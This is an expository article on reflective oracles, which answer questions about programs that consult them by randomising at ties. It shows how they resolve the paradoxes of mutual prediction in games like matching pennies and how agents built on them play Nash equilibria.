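# Reflective oracles and intrinsic randomness in models of agents

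## Why deterministic agents cannot perfectly predict each other

A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about what computer programs will do, including programs that can consult the same device. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proposed it as a foundation for game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what several parties choose. Such questions normally lead to paradox, because a program can ask what it is about to do and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering some questions at random, so an agent that acts on its answers may also act at random. Two agents with the same program and information may therefore act differently, even though they have the same probability of taking each action.

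One can treat those probabilities as facts about the agents or as a measure of what an observer does not know. The choice affects how an agent should reason about copies of itself and about itself at other times. The model includes randomness because of a difficulty that appears even in a very simple game.

### Matching pennies between two programs

In matching pennies, two players simultaneously choose heads or tails. One player, Matcher, wins a dollar if the choices agree, and the other, Mismatcher, wins it if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues suppose that both players are Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with unlimited computing power, no source of randomness, and access to each other's complete source code. Two programs cannot each contain the other's full text, but each can compute it using quining, a standard technique that lets a program reconstruct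 its own text.

A deterministic program's code and starting state fix its choice before play begins. Suppose two such programs can each work out the other's choice, and each picks the winning reply.

Suppose Matcher plays heads. Mismatcher predicts this and plays tails. Matcher predicts that and plays tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. If Matcher plays tails instead, Mismatcher predicts this and plays heads, so Matcher predicts heads and plays heads. Both of Matcher's possible moves therefore lead to a contradiction.

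The argument works only if both agents take definite actions, predict each other accurately, and play a best reply to what they predict. Two programs that always print "heads" can predict each other perfectly, though Mismatcher then loses every time. One-way prediction causes no contradiction either. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016), then a research centre at Oxford, explained that game theorists already had formal models in which a stronger player understands a weaker player's strategy but not the reverse, and that the hard case was players of similar strength.

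The conclusion also does not extend to every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study FairBot, a program that cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots each find such a proof and cooperate, without any randomness. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, defines an equilibrium for players who choose definite actions and know each other's strategies in all possible worlds, but some games have no such equilibrium. Matching pennies is difficult because the players' interests are opposed, so any correct forecast of both moves gives one of them a reason to change. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare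 this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

### Running the opponent's code

Matcher cannot predict Mismatcher's move by running Mismatcher's code if Mismatcher uses the same method. Matcher's simulation of Mismatcher would start by simulating Matcher, which would start by simulating Mismatcher, and so on without end. No simulation ever returns an answer, so neither program makes a move, however fast the hardware. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop in William Goldman's *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to locate the poisoned cup by working out what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks about Westley.

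Randomness can keep two programs from simulating each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes an earlier design of Oesterheld's for the prisoner's dilemma. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs halt with probability 1, because some layer of the simulation eventually cooperates without simulating further. With ε at 0.01, this takes 99 simulations on average.

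The same trick works in matching pennies. Let each program play heads outright with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other, with new coin tosses for every run, and plays the winning reply to what it sees. Write *a* for the probability that Matcher plays heads and *b* for the probability that Mismatcher does. Then

a = ε + (1 − ε)b  and  b = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − a),

which gives a = 1 / (1 + (1 − ε)²). With ε at 0.01, *a* is about 0.505 and *b* about 0.500, and both approach one half as ε shrinks. The programs now halt, but they have stopped predicting each other's moves. A simulation is a separate run with separate tosses, so it yields a sample of how the opponent tends to play and leaves the opponent's actual move open.

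Suppose the players must make definite predictions but have access to a halting oracle. This is a hypothetical device that determines whether any given ordinary program eventually stops or runs forever, which no Turing machine can do in general. Matcher can use it to predict any ordinary opponent that makes a move. Matcher constructs a small program that runs the opponent, stops if the opponent plays heads, and otherwise loops forever, then asks the oracle whether this program stops. If it does, the opponent plays heads; otherwise, the opponent plays tails.

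This works only while Mismatcher has no oracle. If Mismatcher has one too, it is no longer an ordinary program, and the halting oracle does not cover it. A stronger oracle could cover programs that use halting oracles, but not programs that use the stronger oracle itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe the resulting hierarchy, in which machines at each level can answer questions about the levels below but not about their own.

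No device that always gives definite answers can correctly predict every program that uses it. Suppose such a device existed. We could write a program that queries the device about whether the program itself will print heads or tails, and then prints the opposite of the answer. Either answer would be wrong. This is the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true") in the form of a program, and in this case a reflective oracle randomises its answer.

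Even when only one agent is trying to respond to the other, there may be no best reply that a Turing machine can carry out. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) proves that in a large class of repeated games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best reply.

The economist Ken Binmore had made the general point in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). He imagined players who exchange numerical encodings of their programs before the game. A universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program, can then predict its opponents. But in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, Binmore denies that it can do so without error while also playing in the same game. He asked so much of a rational player because he objected to theories in which a player can cope only with opponents who reason the same way.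 In the passage making this objection, which Barasz and colleagues reproduce, such a player is compared to a bridge expert who keeps losing and explains that the others played incorrectly.

Matching pennies shows that two players cannot both foresee each other's moves and choose the best replies, but it does not rule out players who foresee each other's probabilities. It therefore does not establish Binmore's conclusion that perfect rationality is, in this sense, an unattainable ideal.

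### Mixed strategies and what they leave out

Classical game theory allows players to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's plans. The player randomises once to select a plan and then follows it. In a behaviour strategy, the player instead randomises separately at each decision. The two coincide in matching pennies because each player makes only one decision. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own.

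Suppose Mismatcher plays heads with probability *q*. Matcher then wins with probability *q* by playing heads and 1 − *q* by playing tails. If *q* is above one half, Matcher's best reply is heads every time, but then Mismatcher should play tails every time, which contradicts *q* being above one half. A similar contradiction rules out values below one half, so *q* = 1/2. The same reasoning fixes Matcher's probability at one half. The game therefore has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose heads half the time and each wins half the time. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, note that each player can then predict the probabilities of the other's actions but not the action in any given round.

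The equilibrium fits well with causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility (the probability-weighted average of how good the possible outcomes are). Fallenstein and colleagues illustrate the rule with an agent that receives $20 if it outputs 0 and $15 otherwise. The agent considers what would happen if its output were replaced by 0 or by 1, with everything else unchanged, and picks 0. In matching pennies, Matcher holds Mismatcher's probabilities fixed in the same way. When Mismatcher is equally likely to play heads or tails, both actions have the same expected utility for Matcher, so causal decision theory allows either one or a coin toss between them.

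Fallenstein and colleagues also take a condition from the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard that favours the coin toss. An action *self-ratifies* if it still looks best after the agent considers the evidence that it will take that action. Tossing a coin meets this condition. If Matcher instead settles on heads against a good predictor, that is evidence that Mismatcher has foreseen heads and will play tails, so Matcher would rather have played tails.

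Yet the equilibrium does little to explain why anyone would play it. At half and half each player is indifferent, so the payoffs give neither a reason to choose those exact probabilities. Wyeth and colleagues object that Nash equilibrium is not a standard of rational belief, since it is unclear why players who learn from experience should reach any particular equilibrium.

Fallenstein and colleagues object instead to the special treatment of players. To describe a situation as a game, one has to list the players, and the theory gives mixed strategies only to the things on that list. But a player is a physical thing, as much a part of the world as a rock. Demski and Garrabrant also object to splitting the world into agents and everything else, and add that the equilibrium avoids inconsistency only because the agents are told what the world is like. An agent that had to find this out for itself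 would encounter its opponent as one more process in its surroundings, with nothing to mark it as a player.

The complaint is a strong one because it means that the randomness in a mixed strategy needs a source. If the players are programs in a world that itself runs like a program, something in that world has to produce the half-and-half behaviour, which classical theory simply assumes. Researchers are still studying the wider problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe, since an agent surrounded by others who are predicting it has to treat itself as part of the environment.

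### Two senses of acting identically

An agent's *information state* is all the information it can use when it acts, including its program and its observations. A *policy* π assigns each information state *s* a probability distribution over actions, where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of action *a*. Wyeth and colleagues define a strategy similarly, as a function from the player's past actions and observations to a distribution over its next action. A deterministic policy gives one action probability 1 in each information state. The information state includes the results of coin tosses the agent has already seen, but not those of tosses it has yet to make.

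Demski and Garrabrant describe two agents in the same information state, robots with the same source code and the same past experiences. Saying that the robots act identically can mean that they always take the same action, or only that they have the same probability distribution over actions. These meanings are equivalent if the robots' policy is deterministic. But if the policy plays heads with probability *p* and the robots randomise independently, they will act differently with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 0.9 and 50% when *p* is 0.5. Having the same distribution does not guarantee independence. If both robots used the same flip of a fair coin, each would play heads half the time, but they would always act the same way.

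Matching pennies is a problem for the same-action sense, because players with definite actions cannot both foresee each other's moves and respond in the best way. What the same-distribution sense commits a modeller to depends partly on what kind of probability a policy contains. *Chance* is a probability that belongs to a process, and *credence* is a reasoner's degree of belief. Before someone throws a die under a cup, the chance of a six is one in six, at least if one treats the throw as a random process. Once the die has come to rest, nothing random remains, but a person who has not lifted the cup should still have a credence of one in six. Similarly, a modeller who writes π(heads | *s*) = 1/2 could mean that the agent's action is still open, or that it is definite but unobserved.

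## How a reflective oracle answers questions about its own users

Fallenstein and colleagues consider probabilistic Turing machines that can toss a coin with any rational bias and consult an oracle O. A *query* (M, p) is the question of whether such a machine M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, where p is a rational number between 0 and 1. A *call* is a single instance of a machine making a query, to which the oracle returns 1 for "greater" or 0 for "smaller". In the basic definition, M halts with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1.

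An oracle is *reflective* if it meets two conditions for every query (M, p):

- if M outputs 1 with probability above p, O(M, p) returns 1 for certain;
- if M outputs 1 with probability below p, O(M, p) returns 0 for certain.

If the probability that M outputs 1 exactly equals the query's threshold, the oracle may always return 1, always return 0, or randomise with any bias. This loses very little information about ordinary programs. If M tosses a fair coin and outputs the result, then O(M, 0.49) is 1 and O(M, 0.51) is 0, and only the query with threshold 0.5 is uninformative.

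The probability in these conditions is that of M's output when M runs with O itself, and M may query O about anything, including M. The definition therefore tests whether a complete table of answers, with one entry for every query, meets the conditions, but it doesn't say how to work out an answer.

### Each call draws its own answer

Fallenstein and colleagues also assume that different calls are statistically independent, even when they concern the same pair (M, p). Each call uses *fresh randomness*, so a machine that makes the same query twice may get two different answers if the oracle randomises on that query. A table that lists each query's *answer probability*, the probability that the oracle returns 1, therefore describes the oracle completely.

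The two conditions don't imply that the oracle's answers to repeated queries are independent, but independence affects which tables pass the test. Suppose a query has answer probability 1/2, and a machine N makes that query twice and outputs 1 if the answers agree. If the oracle uses fresh randomness each time, N outputs 1 half the time, so O(N, 3/4) must be 0. If the oracle instead uses a *fixed seed*, tossing its coin once and repeating the result whenever the query recurs, N always outputs 1, so O(N, 3/4) must be 1.

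Matching pennies shows why the oracle needs fresh randomness for each call. Suppose Matcher chooses its move by making a single oracle call. Mismatcher knows Matcher's code, so it can make the same call. If the oracle used a fixed seed, Mismatcher would get the same answer as Matcher, play the opposite move, and win every time. With fresh randomness, Mismatcher only gets another draw from the same distribution, which doesn't help if Matcher is equally likely to play heads or tails.

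### Three machines that ask about themselves

With a reflective oracle O, one can write the liar paradox as the program M = 1 − O(M, 1/2). M calls the oracle on itself with threshold 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer.

Let *x* be the answer probability for this query, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If *x* were below 1/2, M would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to return 1 for certain. That would make *x* equal to 1, a contradiction. If *x* were above 1/2, M would output 1 less than half the time, so *x* would have to be 0, which is also a contradiction. Therefore *x* = 1/2. M then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may randomise because the query is a tie. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must give this query an answer probability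 of exactly 1/2.

When an oracle faces a paradox like this, the probability that it returns 1 depends on the threshold. In the liar with a lower threshold, M = 1 − O(M, 1/3), a fair coin toss by the oracle would make M output 1 half the time. That is above 1/3, so the oracle would have to return 1 for certain. The same reasoning as before rules out every value of *x* except the one that produces a tie, where 1 − *x* = 1/3. The oracle must therefore return 1 with probability 2/3, and M outputs 1 with probability 1/3.

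M behaves like a coin with a bias of 1/3, although it contains no coin toss of its own. Changing the threshold to any other rational p gives a coin with bias p. Two machines that both run the program with threshold 1/3 output different bits with probability 4/9, because each makes its own call to the oracle. Any other machine can use the oracle to estimate M's bias to any precision. For example, O(M, 0.33) is 1 and O(M, 0.34) is 0, which places the bias between 0.33 and 0.34 but doesn't reveal which bit M will output next.

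The third machine, M = O(M, 1/2), outputs the oracle's answer, whereas the liar outputs the opposite. M therefore outputs 1 with the same probability *x* that the oracle answers 1. If *x* is above 1/2, the oracle must return 1 for certain, so *x* = 1. If *x* is below 1/2, the oracle must return 0, so *x* = 0. If *x* is exactly 1/2, the oracle may toss a fair coin. The definition allows all three solutions, so M may always output 0, always output 1, or output each with equal probability. A value like 0.7 fails because it is above 1/2 without being 1. The liars force the oracle to randomise because they act against the answer they receive, since self-reference alone does not rule out a deterministic answer.

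### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single table can pass the test for every query at once. Solving for one machine at a time does not show this, because there are infinitely many machines and they can call the oracle about each other. The researchers instead look for a *fixed point*, an assignment of probabilities that stays the same when every machine responds to it.

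The argument is easiest to see for the first liar. Suppose its answer probability is *x*, and the machine runs with an oracle that behaves accordingly. Let F(*x*) be the set of answer probabilities that the definition would then permit. F(*x*) contains only 1 if *x* is below 1/2, only 0 if *x* is above 1/2, and every number from 0 to 1 if *x* is exactly 1/2. A reflective oracle needs an *x* that belongs to F(*x*).

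The graph of F is a horizontal line at height 1 over the left half, a horizontal line at height 0 over the right half, and a vertical segment at 1/2 joining them. Fixed points lie on the diagonal, where the response equals the guess. The diagonal crosses the vertical segment at its midpoint.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a crossing in much more general settings. It requires the possible guesses to form a compact convex set, such as the interval from 0 to 1. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members.) It also requires F(*x*) to be non-empty and convex for every guess, and the graph of F to be closed, which means that the graph includes all its limit points. Dropping any of the following requirements removes the liar's fixed point:

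- **Convex guesses.** If the oracle must be deterministic, the only possible guesses are 0 and 1. The response to 0 is 1 and the response to 1 is 0, so no guess reproduces itself. This is the original paradox.
- **Convex responses.** Suppose we allow any probability as a guess but insist on a definite answer at a tie, so that F(1/2) contains 0 and 1 and nothing between. The graph is still closed, but the vertical segment has lost its interior and the diagonal passes through the gap.
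- **A closed graph.** Suppose a tie always required the answer 1. Every set of responses would be convex, since each would contain a single number. But guesses slightly above 1/2 all have the response 0, and as they approach 1/2 the limiting response of 0 is missing from F(1/2). The response jumps from 1 to 0 without ever meeting the diagonal.

Reflective oracles meet all three requirements because the two conditions apply only to strict inequalities. If M's output probability is strictly above p under some guess, it is also above p under all sufficiently close guesses. The answer must be 1 for each of those close guesses, so the limit of their answers is also 1, as required. If the output probability is exactly p, every answer is permitted, including any limit.

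One complication is that a machine may run for a very long time and make many calls, so it is not obvious that small changes in the table make only small changes in what the machine does. Fallenstein and colleagues deal with this by including the output probabilities in the guess. Each guess assigns an answer probability to every query and also a number eval(M) to every machine M, where a machine part-way through its computation counts as a machine in its own right. The rules connect each machine only to its state one step later. If M's next step is ordinary computation that leads to the state N, then eval(M) must equal eval(N). If M's next step is a coin toss, eval(M) is the weighted average over the two resulting states. For an oracle call with answer probability *q*, which leads to N₁ if the answer is 1 and to N₀ if it is 0,

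eval(M) = *q* · eval(N₁) + (1 − *q*) · eval(N₀).

A machine that has halted gets the value it output. Each rule involves only a few numbers, so it still holds in the limit. At a fixed point, induction on the number of steps shows that eval(M) is the true output probability of any machine that always halts. Because there are infinitely many queries, the proof requires Ky Fan's extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions.

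The theorem guarantees that a suitable table exists but does not construct one. For finite collections of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more concrete proof, which turns the problem into a game. It covers *n* queries, where each query's machine calls the oracle at most B times and only about queries in the same collection. Every query (M, p) has a main player who chooses 0 or 1. Choosing 0 gives a payoff of p, and choosing 1 gives an expected payoff equal to M's probability of outputting 1. The player therefore prefers 1 exactly when the definition requires the answer 1, and at a Nash equilibrium the player's probability of choosing 1 is a valid probability for the oracle to answer 1.

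A machine may make the same query several times and needs an independent random draw for each call, so the game includes B "copy" players for every main player. Each copy randomises on its own and plays a variant of matching pennies against an auxiliary player. In every equilibrium of this variant, the copy uses the same probability as the main player. The game has *n*(2B + 1) players in total. The liar with threshold 1/2 makes one query and one call, so its game has three players. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can find the oracle's answers for the collection.

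### How the definition took shape

The idea resembled game theory from the start. *Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014), an online post that preceded the papers, was partly inspired by mixed strategies and used the kind of fixed-point theorem normally used to prove that Nash equilibria exist. It dealt with logical sentences instead of programs. Its function θ takes two sentences that cannot both be true, and its value is 0 if the first is true, 1 if the second is true, and anything from 0 to 1 if neither is.

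The sentences may mention θ itself, as long as they meet a topological condition. If a sentence is true for one choice of θ, it must also be true for all sufficiently similar choices. An agent could apply θ to the sentences "action A has higher expected utility" and "action B has higher expected utility". If the two actions are equally good, both sentences are false and θ is unconstrained, much as a reflective oracle is at a tie.

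In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano worried that few people could follow the idea in this form, and recalled a version that used Turing machines. Christiano had discussed it with the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April, after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. That oracle took a machine M and a whole number *n*, and returned a number within 1/*n* of the probability that M outputs 1. It had no thresholds, and any randomness was in the number it returned.

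*Forum Digest*, which Taylor wrote under the forum name jessicata (2015), lists a series of posts in which Fallenstein moved from logic to Turing machines and then revised the treatment of machines that may not halt. In the first version with Turing machines, the oracle returned 0 for any program that did not halt for every possible oracle. *Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, January 2015) replaced this rule with one that all the later papers use in some form.

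### Machines that may never halt

A program that predicts its surroundings by considering every possible program will consider some that run forever. *Multibit reflective oracles* explains that no oracle can reliably identify these programs, so that they can be left out, if they can query that same oracle. One could write a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will run forever, and then runs forever exactly when the answer is no. The post's solution is an oracle that treats every machine as though it always produced output and fills in the missing probabilities.

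Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.4, and runs forever with probability 0.3. M would output 1 with probability 0.3 if all the missing probability went to 0, and with probability 0.6 if it all went to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues extend their definition to such cases by changing the second condition: the oracle must now return 0 for certain when M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. For this machine, the oracle must return 1 for thresholds p below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.6, but M's behaviour does not determine the answers in between.

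Later papers differ over what the oracle may do in that gap. Leike and colleagues let it do anything, so it could toss a fair coin at every threshold between 0.3 and 0.6, or return 0 at 0.4 and 1 at 0.5, as though M's probability were both below 0.4 and above 0.5. Wyeth and colleagues use what they call a *step* reflective oracle, which has a single crossover point *q* for each machine. It returns 1 for every threshold below *q* and 0 for every threshold above it, and may randomise only at *q*. In the example, *q* could be any number from 0.3 to 0.6. The existence proof produces an oracle of this kind, with eval(M) as the crossover point.

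The two definitions agree about machines that always halt, because the gap is then a single point. For other machines, the step oracle *completes* the probabilities by treating M as outputting 1 with probability *q* and 0 with probability 1 − *q*. Wyeth and colleagues prefer the step definition partly because it extends to machines with more than two possible outputs. Each output then has its own crossover point, and these points must sum to 1. The looser definition is hard to extend this way.

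A completed probability is partly a convention. It is never lower than the probability that M produces the output, but the oracle can divide the remaining probability in any way. For a machine that never halts, *q* can take any value. Leike and colleagues note that the convention is at least consistent across programs, because a program that runs another program gets the same completion as the program it runs.

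### Finding a probability by binary search

The oracle answers only yes-or-no questions, but a machine can use them to find *q* to any precision. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, queries the midpoint, keeps the upper half if the answer is 1 or the lower half if it is 0, and repeats. For the liar that outputs 1 with probability 1/3, the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 3/8 and 5/16 give the answers 0, 1, 0 and 1, which leaves the interval from 0.3125 to 0.375. Ten queries reduce the interval's width to less than a thousandth.

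These answers are all certain, because repeated halving never lands on 1/3. For the liar with output probability 1/2, however, the first query is a tie. If the oracle returns 1, the search keeps the upper half, every later answer is 0, and the interval converges to 1/2 from above. If it returns 0, every later answer is 1 and the interval converges from below. The path is random, but the limit is always 1/2. Wyeth and colleagues prove that this holds for every machine if the oracle is a step oracle.

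Under the looser definition, the limit of a search can be random. For the machine with the gap from 0.3 to 0.6, this happens if the oracle answers every query in the gap by tossing a fair coin. The first query, at 1/2, falls inside the gap, so half of all searches end up between 0.5 and 0.6 and the other half between 0.3 and 0.5. Leike and colleagues define the completed probability as the average of these limits, so they still obtain one number for each machine, though possibly no search converges to it.

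The search passes M's description to the oracle without running M, which avoids the endless regress in which each player simulates the other. A machine can also sample from M's completed distribution without running M. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 one digit at a time while the search proceeds, stops as soon as the digits determine whether the number is below or above *q*, and outputs 1 if below and 0 if above. With probability 1 this takes finitely many steps. Matcher could use this method to sample a move from Mismatcher's distribution, and would not need the small chance of an outright move that the simulating programs needed in order to halt.

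### What limit computability means

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to arbitrary precision. Suppose one could. Then we could change the earlier liar so that, instead of calling the oracle, it *computes* the answer probability for the query about itself with threshold 1/2, to within 1/3. It outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. This program uses no randomness, so it outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1. The query is therefore not a tie, and the oracle must return the correct answer with certainty. But a precision of 1/3 is enough to distinguish an answer probability of 0 from one of 1, so the program outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which is a contradiction. The original liar leads to no contradiction because a call returns only a single random draw.

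Leike and colleagues nevertheless prove that some reflective oracle is *limit computable*. This means that a program can produce approximations to each answer probability that converge to the correct value, though no one can tell how close the current approximation is. They compare it to an "anytime algorithm", which one can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. The halting problem is also limit computable. A program can guess that another program runs forever, run it, and change the guess if it halts. The guess is eventually correct in every case, but until it changes, one can't know whether it will.

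Their program lists all queries and searches for a consistent table of answer probabilities in stages. At stage *k*, the partial table gives each of the first *k* queries a probability that is a multiple of 1/2^*k*. The program runs the machines in those queries for *k* steps each and checks whether the table already violates the definition of a reflective oracle. If not, it moves to the next stage, where it adds a query and may adjust the earlier entries slightly. If no extension passes the check, it backtracks. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the program can return to any stage only finitely often, and its choices eventually settle. It never runs out of options because the fixed-point theorem guarantees that a reflective oracle exists, and rounding that oracle's entries always gives a path that works. Wyeth and colleagues adapt the search to step oracles with any finite number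 of outputs.

The result applies to only some reflective oracles. Wyeth and colleagues point out that if a machine never halts, an oracle can complete it in any way, including ways that no program can approximate.

Leike and colleagues conclude that no program can correctly decide which programs halt when it must work with every reflective oracle, so reflective oracles are not simply halting oracles. If such a program existed, a machine could use it to compute the limit-computable oracle's answers, and the computing liar would again produce the contradiction. They explain that the oracle randomises some of its answers, which therefore reveal too little information for this to happen.

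Limit computability makes reflective oracles closer to real computers than the fixed-point proof alone suggests. But the program approximates only the table of probabilities, and turning an entry such as 2/3 into an answer still requires a source of randomness.

### When repeated queries give different answers

Fresh randomness can cause trouble for a program that relies on a question having one answer. Kusum (2026) encounters this problem in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits by weighing all the programs that might be producing it, giving more weight to shorter ones. Kusum studies a Solomonoff predictor that uses a step reflective oracle, and asks which other hypotheses one can compute from its forecasts.

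Such a computation repeatedly requests a forecast, specifying the bits so far and the precision it needs. A machine with access to the oracle can supply the forecasts by binary search. Suppose the true forecast is exactly 1/2, the search runs for ten steps, and the machine reports the lower end of the final interval. The first query is a tie. If the oracle returns 1, the machine reports 0.5, and if it returns 0, the machine reports about 0.499. Both are accurate enough. But if the computation makes the same request twice, it may receive both numbers, which no single list of approximations could contain. The computation is guaranteed to work only if all the replies come from one such list, so it could then do anything, including fail to halt.

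Kusum fixes this by storing each approximation and returning the stored value whenever the same request is repeated. All the replies in one simulation are then consistent with a single list of approximations, and the computation yields the intended hypothesis with probability 1. Another run may store 0.499 where this one stored 0.5, but that does not matter because the computation has to describe the same probability distribution for every valid list.

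The oracle still draws a fresh answer for every call, but the simulating program stores these answers and reuses them during a single run, much like a fixed seed. This is safe because the computation needs approximations to a number, and any sufficiently accurate one will do. Reusing answers would be a mistake in a program that needs independent samples. For example, the machine N makes a query twice and outputs 1 if the answers agree. It should output 1 with probability one half, but would always do so if it reused the first answer.

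## The view that randomness belongs to the agent

On the realist reading, the probabilities in an agent model are objective chances. If a policy gives heads a probability of 1/4, the agent's move is not settled until the agent makes it, and the 1/4 does not measure anyone's ignorance. The best support for this view is the rational agent that Fallenstein and colleagues construct. Its program does not toss a coin to choose an action, but its choices can still be random, and all the randomness comes from a single oracle call.

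### An agent built from one oracle call

Suppose an agent must output 0 or 1. Fallenstein and colleagues describe its surroundings with a world program W(*a*), which returns the outcome that would result if the agent output *a*. A utility function gives each outcome a rational number between 0 and 1. The agent should output 1 if W(1) has the higher expected utility, 0 if W(0) does, and either if they are equal.

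Running W(1) and W(0) many times and comparing the averages could bring back the endless regress of mutual simulation, so the agent leaves the comparison to the oracle. Let E be a machine that runs W(1) and W(0) once each, looks up the utilities u(1) and u(0) of the two outcomes, and returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

The difference between the utilities is at least −1 and at most 1, so this is always a valid probability. The agent is then the program

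A = O(E, 1/2).

The agent passes E's description to the oracle, with threshold 1/2, and outputs the oracle's answer. In the earlier example, the agent receives $20 for outputting 0 and $15 otherwise. Dividing these amounts by $20 gives utilities of 1 and 3/4, so E returns 1 with probability (3/4 − 1 + 1)/2 = 3/8. This is below 1/2, so the oracle must return 0, and the agent receives $20.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that A maximises expected utility exactly when O is reflective on the query (E, 1/2), meaning that O meets the two conditions of the definition for that query. The proof takes only a few steps. The outcomes of W(1) and W(0) may themselves be random, but E's overall probability of returning 1 is the average of the expression above, which is

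(expected utility of action 1 − expected utility of action 0 + 1) / 2.

This is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better and below 1/2 exactly when action 0 is better. A reflective oracle must return 1 for certain in the first case and 0 for certain in the second, and a maximiser must output the same. Since A outputs whatever the oracle returns, these are the same requirement. If the two actions are equally good, neither definition restricts the answer.

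An agent with more than two actions can compare action 0 with action 1, then the winner with action 2, and so on. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to agents that plan over many steps, replacing u with a discounted sum of future rewards. Such an agent can already estimate the value of each action to any precision, but they point out that it still needs the final oracle call to handle ties. If two values are exactly equal, a program that refines its estimates until one is shown to be larger will run forever, while the oracle call always returns an action.

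### From several such agents to a Nash equilibrium

In this construction, W can contain other agents. Each agent makes one oracle call and halts, so another agent's world program can safely run it.

For *n* agents, let F be a program that takes all *n* actions and returns an outcome. Agent *i*'s world program W*ᵢ* inserts a given action for agent *i*, runs the other agents' programs to get their actions, and passes the whole list to F. E*ᵢ* compares agent *i*'s two actions as before, using agent *i*'s own utilities, and A*ᵢ* = O(E*ᵢ*, 1/2). With two agents, E₁ contains A₂, which contains the description of E₂, which contains A₁. Quining makes it possible to write such programs, and running them causes no regress because E₁ runs A₂, but A₂ queries the oracle about E₂ instead of running it.

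Let *sᵢ* be the probability that A*ᵢ* outputs 1. Theorem 4.1 states that these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when O is reflective on all the queries (E*ᵢ*, 1/2). In a Nash equilibrium, each player gives positive probability only to actions that maximise its expected utility against the other players' strategies. When W*ᵢ* runs the other agents, each makes its own call to the oracle, so agent *i* faces independent draws from those strategies. Its expected utility in W*ᵢ* therefore equals its expected payoff in the game, and Theorem 4.1 follows by applying Theorem 3.1 to every agent.

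So every reflective oracle makes these agents play a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues also show that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. They use a stronger version of the existence theorem, which shows that the answer probabilities for some queries can be fixed and answers that meet the definition still exist for all the others. They fix the answer probability for each query (E*ᵢ*, 1/2) at its equilibrium value *sᵢ* and use the theorem to get the remaining answers. The fixed answers also meet the definition, because they come from an equilibrium.

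In the model, the oracle's answer is the event that makes a player's move random. Classical game theory leaves out such a source of randomness, and supplying one is much of the appeal of the realist reading.

### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

In ordinary matching pennies, both players choose heads with probability 1/2, so it is hard to see what each probability depends on. Suppose instead that player 1 wins 1 if both play heads and 1/3 if both play tails, while player 2 still wins 1 whenever the choices differ. In each cell, player 1's payoff comes first.

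| | Player 2 plays heads | Player 2 plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 plays tails | 0, 1 | 1/3, 0 |

Let action 1 be heads, and let *s₁* and *s₂* be the players' probabilities of heads. Player 1 expects *s₂* from heads and (1 − *s₂*)/3 from tails. Player 2 expects 1 − *s₁* from heads and *s₁* from tails. Putting these into the formula for E gives

probability that E₁ returns 1 = (1 + 2*s₂*) / 3,

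probability that E₂ returns 1 = 1 − *s₁*.

If *s₂* were above 1/4, E₁ would return 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to make player 1 always play heads. E₂ would then never return 1, so the oracle would have to make player 2 always play tails, and *s₂* would be 0. If *s₂* were below 1/4, player 1 would always play tails, E₂ would always return 1, and *s₂* would be 1. Each case contradicts its assumption about *s₂*, so *s₂* = 1/4.

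The oracle therefore randomises when player 2 calls it, which it may do only if the query (E₂, 1/2) is a tie. A tie requires 1 − *s₁* = 1/2, so *s₁* = 1/2. Under every reflective oracle, player 1 must play heads with probability 1/2 and player 2 with probability 1/4. Player 1's expected payoff is then 1/4 from either action, and player 2's is 1/2.

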